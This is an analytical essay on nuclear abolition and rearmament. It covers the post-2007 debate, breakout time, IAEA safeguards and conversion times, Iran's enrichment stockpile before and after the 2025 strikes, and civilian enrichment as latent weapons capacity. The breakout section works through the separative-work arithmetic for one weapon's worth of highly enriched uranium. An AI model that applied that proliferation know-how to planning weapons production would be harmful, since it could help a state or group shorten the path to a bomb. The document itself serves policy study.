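# Nuclear Abolition and the Problem of Rearmament: Breakout, Hedging and Enforcement in a World at Zero

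## What nuclear zero means and how the debate after 2007 began

Nuclear abolition is the proposal that every state give up its nuclear weapons and that no state build them again. People have argued for it since 1945, and for most of that time the dispute was over whether it would be wise. The dispute changed in January 2007, when George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn endorsed the goal in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007). All four were senior figures in American Cold War policy, and between them they had run the State Department, the Pentagon and the Senate Armed Services Committee. Strategists who took them at their word had to ask the more practical question of what would stop somebody from rebuilding the weapons once they were gone.

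Nine states have nuclear weapons today. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimated the total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Armed forces hold about 9,745 of these for potential use, including 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft. The remaining 2,442 are retired and awaiting dismantlement. The figures for each state come from SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026).

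| State | All warheads | In military stockpiles | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 620 | 34 |
| France | 370 | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The world total of nuclear warheads peaked above 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are taking apart old warheads. Usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025, and Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon outnumber the dismantled ones. All of these numbers are estimates, and they are getting harder to make because governments publish less than they did and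 the last treaty under which Washington and Moscow exchanged data on their long-range forces expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### The material, the treaty and the Council

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, today almost always in gas centrifuges. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent and weapons need around 90 percent, but the same kind of machine can produce either. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and reprocessing separates it chemically from the spent fuel. For most would-be builders, getting fissile material is the hardest part of making a weapon, so international controls concentrate on it.

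Those controls are called safeguards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna runs them. States declare their civilian nuclear material, and inspectors check that none has gone missing. The agency uses a unit called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which it can no longer rule out a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors can report that a government has seized its own uranium, but they cannot prevent it from doing so.

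The duty to accept safeguards comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, to which nearly every state belongs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Under the treaty, the five states that had tested weapons before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states, and all other parties promise never to acquire the bomb. In return, Article IV confirms the right of all parties to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article VI commits them all to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament.

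Both articles are vaguer than their admirers suggest. Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and many governments read it as covering both. Shultz and colleagues summarized Article VI as a promise by the five to "divest themselves of these weapons over time", which overstates the text, since it obliges them only to negotiate. Perkovich and Acton, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, concede in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that lawyers dispute the article's precise meaning. They also base the duty to disarm on the 1995 agreement to extend the treaty indefinitely. The other parties, they argue, would never have agreed to this if the five had denied any obligation to pursue disarmament.

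If the IAEA finds a breach, it reports to the United Nations Security Council, the body that can impose binding sanctions or authorize force. Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent, and any one of them can veto a substantive decision. These five, the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, are also the states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-armed. The Council therefore cannot act against any of them without that state's consent, or against a friendly state that one of them chooses to protect.

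### What zero would leave standing

Nuclear zero is a world in which no state possesses an assembled nuclear weapon and a ban on possession binds everyone. Without the ban, nobody would have grounds for complaint when a new weapon appeared. The definition covers only assembled weapons, so it leaves room for some awkward cases.

A state that takes apart its last warhead and stores the fissile core in a vault is at zero, because it has no assembled weapon, although it still holds the ingredient that is hardest to make. A retired warhead that is still in one piece breaks zero, however old it is. Negotiators could add a rule that cores must be destroyed or placed under foreign guard. Promises about such material can also lapse. Russia stores 25 tonnes of plutonium from former weapons at Mayak, in the Urals, and pledged not to use it for military purposes. According to the tables that accompany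 Kristensen and Korda's count, a Russian law of October 2025 may have renounced that pledge.

A weapons laboratory is also compatible with zero, because it contains physicists, test records and computers but no bombs. Perkovich and Acton expect that states which once had arsenals would keep the know-how, and probably enough infrastructure to rebuild at least a small number of weapons "rather quickly". A treaty could close the laboratory, but its former staff would keep their knowledge.

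Germany and the Netherlands have no nuclear weapons of their own, but each has a large plant that legally enriches uranium for reactor fuel under safeguards. The Dutch plant at Almelo has at least 85 times the capacity that SIPRI's tables give for Iran's plant at Natanz in early 2025, before the Israeli and American attacks. Few governments worry about Almelo, because they trust the Dutch. Perkovich and Acton add that the major powers tolerate the risks of civilian nuclear industry partly because they have nuclear weapons, which they believe would deter a state from cheating. Without those weapons, they would tolerate less risk.

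In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling (2009) recalled asking in 1976 whether India, which had exploded a nuclear device two years earlier, "had" the bomb. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army. It doesn't really, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He argued that a proper answer about nuclear weapons is a schedule showing how many a government could produce and by when. For a state at zero, the schedule starts at zero, and the later figures depend on what the state has kept. Schelling concluded that if a world without nuclear weapons means one in which nobody has the means to mobilize them, "there can be no such world".

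Writers on the subject often blur four terms for what a state might do with the assets in those later columns. If Britain dismantled its 225 warheads along with everybody else, it would still have a civilian enrichment plant at Capenhurst, about 117 tonnes of plutonium outside its weapons program, and people who know how to design a warhead. That is its *latent capacity*, which it would have even if no minister ever thought about weapons again. If a cabinet that distrusted Russia deliberately kept a design team on the payroll so that Britain could go back, that would be *hedging*. The assets might be nearly the same, but the government would be keeping them for a purpose. *Breakout* would begin when a later cabinet set out, secretly or openly, to build weapons in breach of the ban. Since Britain once had an arsenal, the rebuilding would also be *reconstitution*.

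Germany could break out too, starting from its plant at Gronau, but it has never had an arsenal and so has nothing to reconstitute. If the ban allowed a state to withdraw after due notice, Britain could reconstitute its arsenal without breaking out. Neighbors would have the most trouble telling latent capacity from hedging, because the difference is one of motive, which inspectors cannot determine by counting centrifuges and weighing plutonium.

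### From the *Wall Street Journal* to Prague

The article of January 4, 2007 grew out of a conference at Stanford's Hoover Institution, where Shultz and the physicist Sidney Drell had gathered former officials to reconsider the 1986 Reykjavik summit. At the summit, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons but failed to agree.

Shultz and colleagues based their case on proliferation. They argued that deterrence had worked between two superpowers that learned over decades to avoid accidents and misjudgments. North Korea had now tested a weapon and Iran was enriching uranium. New nuclear states would lack the superpowers' experience, and terrorists would be outside the logic of deterrence. Relying on nuclear weapons was therefore becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective". States without the weapons had also grown skeptical that the nuclear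 powers meant to keep their side of the treaty. Shultz and colleagues thought other countries would not see practical measures as fair or urgent without the larger goal of abolition.

Most of what they proposed would make sense with or without abolition: smaller arsenals, longer decision times before launch, a ban on nuclear tests, better security for fissile material, and international control over enrichment. They had a single sentence on how to keep the world at zero, which called for "effective measures to impede or counter" threatening nuclear conduct. A second article followed on January 15, 2008. *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2024) reprints both. By then, former officials including Madeleine Albright, James Baker, Robert McNamara and Colin Powell had indicated general support, and Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, had spoken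 in favor of the idea in June 2007. The second article also had one sentence on cheating, which called for agreement on how to deter secret breakout or respond to it.

Perkovich and Acton's paper came out in September 2008 as number 396 in the Adelphi series of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. The British Foreign Office partly commissioned it, according to *Launch of Adelphi 396* by the arms-control think tank BASIC. The paper is about how disarmament could be achieved safely, "not whether it should be tried", and its chapters cover political conditions, verification, the civilian nuclear industry, enforcement and hedging.

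Perkovich and Acton took up the problems of enforcement early because they thought governments would not begin the necessary changes without a shared sense that the goal was realistic, which was impossible while nobody had worked out what the last step involved. They disagreed with the argument that states would solve these problems as they disarmed, since they would never agree to the last step otherwise. They noted that none of the nuclear-weapon states at the time had even one official assigned full time to working out how it could verifiably decommission its whole arsenal.

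They also argued that the burden of abolition would extend beyond the nuclear-armed states. To make rearmament detectable, every country with reactors, enrichment or reprocessing plants, uranium reserves or even transshipment ports would have to accept more intrusive inspection than it does now. All states would have to be more willing to enforce the rules than they have been. Some readers of the drafts complained that they made abolition look too easy, while others did not want them published because they made it look too hard.

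At the outset they dismissed the objection that nuclear weapons "cannot be disinvented". They replied that nothing can be disinvented, yet states have banned the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and nobody tolerates gas chambers. For them, the important question was whether inspectors could verify a ban and keep the risk of cheating small. The reply is only partly convincing. BASIC pointed out that gas chambers never had the political and defense functions that nuclear weapons have, and a state gives something up more easily when it does not believe its survival depends on it. At the paper's launch Sir Michael Quinlan, long the leading nuclear thinker in Britain's Ministry of Defence, said that he would not eliminate the weapons even with a magic wand, because "a lot else has to change" first.

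Perkovich and Acton then invited criticism from outside the small circle of mostly American and British experts who usually debated the subject. In 2009 the Carnegie Endowment republished the paper with 17 responses from experts in thirteen countries, among them the British strategist Lawrence Freedman, the former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo, Pan Zhenqiang from China, V. R. Raghavan from India, Sameh Aboul-Enein from Egypt and Ian Hore-Lacy, a writer from the nuclear industry. The two editors closed the volume with an essay on the disagreements.

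The campaign aimed at the general public started in the same months. Global Zero launched in Paris on December 9, 2008, with the backing of 100 international leaders, and promised to work out phased, verified reductions to zero (Global Zero 2008). Its supporters included Jimmy Carter, Mikhail Gorbachev and Desmond Tutu, and Scientific American's *No nukes* reported a target of 25 years, or 2033. Its founders were Matt Brown and Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar. Sleight, who joined the group as an intern, recalled in *Remarks for the inaugural Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture* (2023) that Blair believed disarmament needed an "inside game" among officials as well as a public movement.

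During the 2008 American presidential campaign, both Barack Obama and John McCain spoke in favor of a world without nuclear weapons. In Prague on April 5, 2009, President Obama declared America's commitment "to seek the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons", but added that the goal might not be reached in his lifetime and that the United States would keep an effective arsenal as long as such weapons existed. He promised to seek ratification of the test-ban treaty and a new treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. North Korea had launched a long-range rocket that morning, and Obama responded by insisting that violations of the rules must be punished, though he did not say who would punish a great power. The abolition movement lost momentum within a few years.

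Schelling judged this the first serious discussion of complete nuclear disarmament since the schemes for general disarmament collapsed in the 1960s, and he noted that it was taking place among people who make and study nuclear policy professionally. The question of how a ban would hold had come up before, and Schelling himself had published an article on the role of deterrence in total disarmament in 1962. Former secretaries of state, a British ministry and an American president had now given people a new reason to work on it.

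Schelling was not altogether pleased with the resulting analyses. Hardly any that he had come across questioned the goal, and none explicitly asked why a world without nuclear weapons should be safer than a world with some. A few people had disputed the goal openly, including the former defense secretary Harold Brown and the former CIA director John Deutch, who called it a fantasy in the *Wall Street Journal* in November 2007. But most of those who now asked how to keep the world at zero assumed that the world would be better off there.

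## How long a disarmed state would need to rebuild a weapon

Schelling asked for a schedule of rearmament because a single date leaves out most of what a rival government wants to know. He gave two rough estimates. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons, and it had to invent them first. India, which has already built some, might need a few weeks after disarming, or less if it kept its people and supplies ready.

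Breakout time depends on the number of weapons, so T(n) here means the time from the decision to rearm until a government has n usable weapons. A neighbor who fears blackmail cares about T(1), while a general staff cares about T(50) because it wants to know when an opponent would have enough weapons for some to survive an attack. Two states can have the same T(1) and very different values of T(50) if one has hidden a single bomb's worth of plutonium and the other has a large enrichment plant.

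In public argument, people mostly use "breakout time" more narrowly, to mean the time needed to produce the fissile material for one bomb. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023) shows the confusion this causes. The article reported an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group run by the former inspector David Albright. The institute gave a schedule, as Schelling wanted, with enough weapon-grade uranium for six weapons by the end of the first month. But the headline presented an estimate of uranium production as an estimate of how soon Iran could have a weapon.

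### From the decision to a usable weapon

To rearm, a government has to decide to do so, obtain fissile material, build a weapon from it, and have a way to deliver it to a target. Much of this work can overlap, so breakout can take less time than the four steps would take one after another. A good deal of the work can also happen before anyone breaks a rule about nuclear material.

Preparation can shorten fabrication more than any other stage. Perkovich and Acton describe a worst case in which a state designs its weapon, makes all the non-fissile parts, and masters the manufacture of the core before it seizes any safeguarded material. It might then have a weapon within days, "or even hours", of the seizure. They point out that China made its first core in one day.

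A disarmed state could also have delivery systems ready in advance, since a ban on nuclear weapons would not cover ordinary military aircraft and missiles. Schelling expected governments at zero to have plans to "mobilize or commandeer" them. A bomb carried under an aircraft is easier to build than a warhead that fits on a missile, so a careful timeline would estimate the two separately.

The decision stage complicates estimates of breakout time because it sets when the count starts. A cabinet might order studies for five years, let engineers build and test components in the name of keeping up their skills, and formally decide to rebuild only in the sixth year. Its breakout time would be very short if measured from the formal decision, but more than five years if measured from the first study. For most of that time, outsiders might see nothing they could call a breach.

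Obtaining the fissile material differs from the other stages because nothing can substitute for the material and the IAEA counts it. It is also the stage whose length analysts can calculate.

### The arithmetic of enrichment

An enrichment plant splits a stream of uranium into a small stream with more uranium-235 and a large one with less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), and the formula is

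S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x)).

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The value function, V, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either isotope. Because enrichment conserves the mass of each isotope, F = P(p − w)/(f − w) and W = F − P.

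Take one significant quantity, the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA uses as its unit. At 90 percent enrichment this is 27.8 kilograms of uranium. The feed is natural uranium, with 0.711 percent uranium-235, and the operator leaves 0.3 percent in the waste. The plant then takes in 6,062 kilograms and discards 6,035. V comes to 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so that

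S ≈ 49 + 34,828 − 29,517 ≈ 5,360 SWU.

An operator in a hurry can leave more uranium-235 in the waste. If the waste contains 0.4 percent uranium-235, the enrichment work falls to about 4,730 SWU but requires eight tonnes of natural uranium instead of six. The usual round figure of 5,000 SWU lies between the two SWU figures.

A plant with a rated capacity of one million SWU a year, enough to fuel perhaps eight large power reactors, does about 2,740 SWU a day. It would enrich enough uranium for a weapon in just under two days. A country that doubles its enrichment capacity for sound commercial reasons also halves the time this step would take, which is the main reason abolitionists worry about controls on civilian plants.

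How quickly a state could rebuild a weapon depends as much on its starting material as on its centrifuges. Enriching natural uranium to the 5 percent that power reactors use takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent, for the same amount of uranium-235, and enriching it to 60 percent takes about 97 percent of the work. A state with a large store of reactor fuel would therefore have only about a third of the enrichment work left, and a state with uranium at 60 percent would have very little.

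Two days is a lower bound on the enrichment stage alone, at a plant whose staff make no mistakes, and a bomb would take longer. The rated capacity applies to a plant running steadily and making the product its machines were connected to make. Operators who switched to weapon-grade output would have to rearrange the flow, lose some output while they did it, and wait for the first material to come through. Enrichment also produces a gas, which the state would still have to turn into metal and then into parts. Most governments would want more than one weapon before they revealed what they were doing.

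### The IAEA's clock

The IAEA uses a related measure called conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted nuclear material into finished metal parts for a weapon. Perkovich and Acton give the agency's figures as a month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium and a year for low-enriched uranium, and say these "may well be significant overestimates".

The agency's own more detailed figures partly bear them out. The IAEA, in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), gives these ranges:

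| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as pure compounds, unused mixed fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months |

The ranges for material that is ready to use are all under a month, and the range for low-enriched uranium goes up to a year.

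According to the glossary, the agency's estimates assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested its processes, and has built, assembled and tested the non-nuclear components. They exclude the time needed to transport the diverted material, assemble the weapon, or do anything afterwards. Conversion time is therefore a well-prepared state's breakout time minus the last steps. It is far too short an estimate for an unprepared state and slightly too long for the worst case that Perkovich and Acton describe.

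Inspectors use these figures to decide how often to inspect. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the rule that detection time "should correspond approximately to estimated conversion times". According to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025), IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium. If a state removed a bomb's worth of metal the day after an inspection and needed 7 to 10 days to make the parts, it could finish almost three weeks before the inspectors returned.

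The rule also permits longer detection times in countries, such as Japan, where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. This is a sensible way to spend a limited inspection budget, since these countries have given little cause for suspicion. At zero, though, the same rule would send inspectors least often to some of the countries that could rearm fastest.

### Detect, decide, act

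For enforcement to stop a breakout, and not merely to punish it, other governments have to finish before the violator does:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time.

Warning time is the breakout time left after detection, so the condition can also be read as requiring governments to decide and act within the warning time.

Most proposals for better safeguards aim to detect violations sooner. Perkovich and Acton argue that this is usually the wrong target. The world learned of Iran's secret enrichment program in August 2002, which they consider timely, but the Security Council did not pass its first sanctions resolution until December 2006. Finding the plant a few months earlier would have changed little. Part of the delay came from a dispute over evidence. Russia and China wanted proof of Iran's intentions, which takes time to collect even without obstruction.

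Perkovich and Acton think governments would probably respond faster to a grave breach, such as the open diversion of material, if every state had given up nuclear weapons. They doubt that a faster response would be enough. If a state had prepared everything in advance, a Security Council decision within days might come too late, and air strikes would help only if somebody knew where the weapons workshop was.

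Breakout time and warning time both depend on how a state cheats. If it expels the inspectors and seizes a commercial plant, everyone knows within hours, so nearly all of the breakout time is warning time, though there may be very little of it. If it builds a secret plant, breakout may take years, but most of that time may pass before anyone notices, leaving enforcers little time to respond.

The condition also depends on the number of bombs, n, used in T(n). If a single untested bomb would deter other governments from intervening, they must stop the state before T(1). If they would still act against a state with three or four, they have longer. Even if they could not stop it in time, the prospect of years of isolation might deter a government from building a bomb. But a state that breaks out because it fears for its survival will care less about isolation than about being stopped in time,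 so the inequality matters most in that case.

### Three kinds of disarmed state

How quickly a former nuclear power, such as Britain or India, could rearm some years after zero depends on what the disarmament treaty required it to do with its material. If the cores of its old warheads were kept in a vault, the state could seize them and, with people who had done the work before, reassemble the weapons in a matter of days. If the treaty had required it to turn the metal into oxide, converting the oxide back into weapon parts would take one to three weeks by the IAEA's estimate. If it had diluted its uranium to make reactor fuel, the estimate would be three to twelve months. The state would also have weapon designs that passed their tests, records of how it built them, and an air force that once trained to carry them. A state that once had hundreds of warheads could also go from its first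 rebuilt warhead to its fiftieth faster than any other state.

Japan is the standard example of a state that has never had the bomb but has a full civilian fuel cycle. It enriches uranium and owns several tonnes of separated plutonium stored in Japan, plus a larger quantity in Britain and France. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms, so each tonne contains 125 significant quantities. If material were the only constraint, Japan's T(100) would hardly differ from its T(1). Perkovich and Acton note that critics often call the country's reprocessing program a way of keeping a "bomb in the basement".

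The agency's figures for plutonium compounds imply that Japan could make its first weapon in one to three weeks. This is a minimum and almost certainly misleading, because it assumes a tested process and a finished set of non-nuclear components, and there is no public evidence that Japan has either. Without them, the breakout time would depend on how long design and fabrication took Japanese engineers, who have excellent industry behind them but no experience of weapons. Several months looks optimistic, and a few years would not be surprising if the government insisted on a test or on a warhead for a missile. People who call Japan weeks away from the bomb and people who call it years away may agree about the plutonium and differ only about how much of this preparation Japan has already done.

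The IAEA's time estimates do not apply to a state that has reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. The agency's table gives three to twelve months for the state's fresh fuel and one to three months for the plutonium in its spent fuel, but the agency assumes that the necessary plant exists. It based its inspection criteria on the premise that it could not rule out such capabilities in any country. That assumption is prudent for inspectors, but it makes the ranges a poor forecast of how long such a state would need.

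A state with only reactors would first have to build a plant to make fissile material, which has proved slow. Iran began its centrifuge program in 1985, and it was still at an early stage when outsiders exposed it in 2002. Libya never got centrifuges to work properly. Perkovich and Acton took these cases as evidence that the difficulty of the technology is itself a barrier, though they expected it to weaken as more countries acquired advanced industry. For now, a reactors-only state would probably need years to break out, and its work would give other governments the most to notice. The exception would be a state that bought or stole fissile material, whose breakout time would depend mostly on how much fabrication work it had done beforehand.

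### Iran before and after June 2025

Iran has never had nuclear weapons and denies wanting them, but no country's breakout time has received more attention. The estimates show how bombing affects the time needed for different stages of building a weapon.

By the spring of 2025, Iran had almost eliminated the time it would need to produce the material for a weapon. Fortune (2025) reported that the IAEA counted 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on May 17, up 133.8 kilograms from its February report. About 42 kilograms is theoretically enough for one weapon, so Iran was adding roughly one weapon's worth a month. JINSA, a hawkish Washington advocacy group, estimated in its *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025) that enriching the whole stock to 90 percent would take less than a month.

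Before the attacks, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need three to six months to finish a bomb, according to unnamed sources cited in Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. If producing the uranium for one weapon would have taken at most a few weeks, the analysts must have allotted most of that time to building the device.

Sources disagree about how much of that work Iran had already done. American agencies and the IAEA hold that Tehran stopped developing a warhead in 2003. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) claimed in *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* that work on a weapon was "steadily making progress" in secret. If they were right, the estimate of three months was too long. Inspectors could not settle the question by counting uranium, because the disputed work need not involve any.

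Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. According to Albright's institute, cited in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), nearly 22,000 centrifuges were out of action and there was "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at those plants. American intelligence agencies raised their estimate of the time Iran would need to build a weapon to between nine months and a year, which was three to nine months longer than before the attack.

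Destroying Iran's entire known enrichment industry gained only a modest delay because Iran had already enriched so much uranium. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimated that on June 13, 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment. It had another 184.1 kilograms at up to 20 percent, 6,024.4 at up to 5 percent and 2,391.1 at up to 2 percent. Since nearly all the work of enriching the 60 percent material to weapons grade is already done, a plant far smaller than those at Natanz could finish it.

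The estimate had not changed two months into a second war, which began on February 28, 2026, according to Ynetnews. American attacks had focused on conventional forces, and Eric Brewer, a former intelligence analyst on Iran, said that as far as anyone knew the country still had all of its nuclear material, probably deep underground.

The size of Iran's enriched uranium stock is seriously uncertain. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, on the International Atomic Energy Agency's report of November 13, 2026, gives the unverified stock as 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched material. The second figure is exactly the sum of the three lower grades from June 2025. The agency is therefore repeating a seventeen-month-old estimate for material it is supposed to check every month. Its director general, Rafael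 Grossi, wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some material.

The IAEA is also unsure about Iran's centrifuges. The day before the first attack, Iran announced a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13 but had to cancel. In November 2026 they still did not know whether the plant was running or held any nuclear material, according to Interfax's *МАГАТЭ неизвестно расположение и состояние четвертого иранского объекта по обогащению урана*. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production years before the war, after Iran restricted inspections in 2021 and removed the monitoring equipment in 2022. It says it cannot reconstruct the record.

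Iran would need less than nine months if it had a working plant at Isfahan or a hidden store of centrifuges. It could need longer because Israel has killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. Albright, who is usually among the more alarmed observers, told Ynetnews that the killings made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended. "Nine months to a year" is a reasonable central guess, with a wide margin on both sides.

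Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that the strikes, by destroying air defenses, left Iran less able to protect its nuclear sites during a dash for the bomb. If so, they also shortened the time that enforcers would need to act, which is a gain even if the breakout time stayed the same.

Detection became harder even as the estimated time to build a weapon grew. Before June 2025 inspectors were in Iranian plants almost daily, and they last visited Fordow and the pilot plant at Natanz on June 10 and 11. They would have discovered a diversion quickly, leaving nearly all of the three to six months as warning time. By November 2026 they had gone seventeen months without access to any of the bombed sites, although the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported.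 Other governments now depend on satellites, spies and defectors to learn that Iran has started work on a weapon, which would take nine months. If these sources were six months late, the warning time would be three months, no better than the shortest estimate before the bombing.

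## Civilian nuclear industry as latent weapons capacity

Before the attacks of 2025, Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow had about a tenth of one percent of the world's enrichment capacity. Nearly all the rest makes reactor fuel. The plants listed in the tables that accompany Kristensen and Korda's count have a combined capacity of roughly 65 million SWU a year. At 5,000 SWU per weapon, they could enrich enough uranium for 13,000 weapons a year, more than all the warheads that now exist. Civilian stores also hold most of the world's separated plutonium.

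| State | Enrichment capacity (million SWU a year) | Separated plutonium outside weapons use (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 29.0 | 106 |
| China | 10.7–11.7 | 0.04 (declared for 2016) |
| France | 7.5 | 99 |
| Netherlands | 5.1 | negligible |
| United Kingdom | 4.5 | 117 |
| United States | 4.3 | 49 |
| Germany | 3.6 | negligible |
| Japan | 0.075 (idle) | 44 |
| India | 0.02–0.03 (military) | about 11 |

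### The circular problem

Perkovich and Acton describe a standoff between states with and without nuclear weapons. Important states without them are reluctant to consider new limits on their civilian nuclear industry until the nuclear-armed states commit to a plan for disarmament. The nuclear-armed states will not give up their last weapons until they are confident that stronger rules will keep everyone else from building any.

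A second inequality makes this worse. Only a few states enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and a rule against new plants would make that division permanent. In 2008 Brazil, Egypt, Iran and South Africa rejected binding rules. Suppliers had proposed guaranteed fuel deliveries, in some versions only to states that gave up their own plants. Perkovich and Acton thought voluntary restraint was the most governments would accept in the near term, but too weak to inspire confidence in the long run.

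The Brazilian diplomat Achilles Zaluar disagreed with this account in *A Realistic Approach to Nuclear Disarmament*. He argued that disarmament and safeguards could not be traded for each other, because disarmament is about security while safeguards are about expense, confidentiality and technological secrets. He also warned that challenging a state's right to the fuel cycle pushes undecided governments to exercise it. Yet he expected states without weapons to resist making new concessions in exchange for disarmament commitments they had already received, which is one side of the standoff that Perkovich and Acton describe.

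Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Nuclear Industry and Strengthened Safeguards*, replied that separating the two issues might be ideal but was not realistic. They preferred an idea from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that because Article VI binds all parties to the treaty, states without weapons also have a disarmament duty, which includes negotiating over international control of the fuel cycle. On this reading, Brazil would not be doing the nuclear powers a favor by negotiating.

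The spread of enrichment feared in 2008 has mostly not happened. Perkovich and Acton named Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Iran and South Africa as states that wanted an enrichment program or had begun one. Iran went ahead, and Brazil runs a plant that could enrich enough uranium for ten or twelve weapons a year. Argentina announced in 2015 that it was reopening an old plant, but there is no evidence of production. Neither Canada nor South Africa appears in SIPRI's list of significant plants. Zaluar's prediction that the great majority of states would go on buying fuel, because the fuel cycle is expensive and difficult, has so far been right.

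That makes the dilemma less urgent for today's nonproliferation policy, but it helps much less with abolition. Most of the world's capacity belongs to states that would have just given up their arsenals and would be watching each other's plants.

### Better safeguards

The mildest remedy leaves the plants in national hands and improves inspection. Perkovich and Acton suggest the IAEA could start its accounting earlier, at yellowcake, the uranium concentrate that mines ship. This would make it harder to supply a secret plant with undeclared uranium. The agency could also cover other materials that work in a bomb, notably neptunium-237. It could inspect more often, though it has been inspecting less often. It could also redesign the whole system to catch much smaller diversions, but this would be very expensive.

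Earlier accounting would not close the route entirely. Hore-Lacy, in *Nuclear Power and Proliferation*, noted that one weapon needs as little as five tonnes of natural uranium. A government that did not care about cost could extract that much from most granites, or even from seawater.

The larger weakness is that most of these measures protect only declared material at declared sites. An undeclared plant is harder to find, especially a small centrifuge plant, and the IAEA may be unable to prove it exists without going inside. The state would refuse entry, and the Security Council might then decline to back the inspectors without stronger evidence than they could collect from outside.

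Perkovich and Acton conclude that safeguards could support abolition only if governments accepted a lower standard of proof, such as a balance of probabilities. Governments have not always acted even on solid findings. When the IAEA discovered South Korea's undeclared enrichment and reprocessing experiments, the United States lobbied the agency's board not to find its ally in non-compliance.

National intelligence agencies could fill part of the gap. Perkovich and Acton knew of no state, with the possible exception of the wartime United States, that had run a significant secret fuel-cycle plant without arousing strong suspicion in a country with good intelligence. That record is encouraging, but it cannot include plants that nobody ever suspected. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea also acquired nuclear weapons despite such suspicion.

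The most useful addition might be a search for weaponization, the kind of design and component work at issue in the dispute over Iran. Inspectors now have little authority to investigate military research that involves no nuclear material. Governments also disagree about what would count as evidence of weaponization, apart from certain weapon components and a few activities.

### International ownership

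Proposals to take the plants away from governments date from the start of the debate. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to work out how to control atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international agency that would carry out the dangerous activities itself and leave the rest in national and private hands. Acheson's committee agreed that an agency with "merely police-like powers" over national programs offered little hope.

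*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called for an international agency to own or lease the world's useful supplies of uranium and thorium. Its plan would have made violations easier to prove. If only an international agency may run enrichment plants, inspectors who find a national one do not have to show what it is for.

The agency would have taken control in stages, starting with raw materials and ending with explosives. The United States could have kept making bombs until a later stage, which the consultants did not specify. Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

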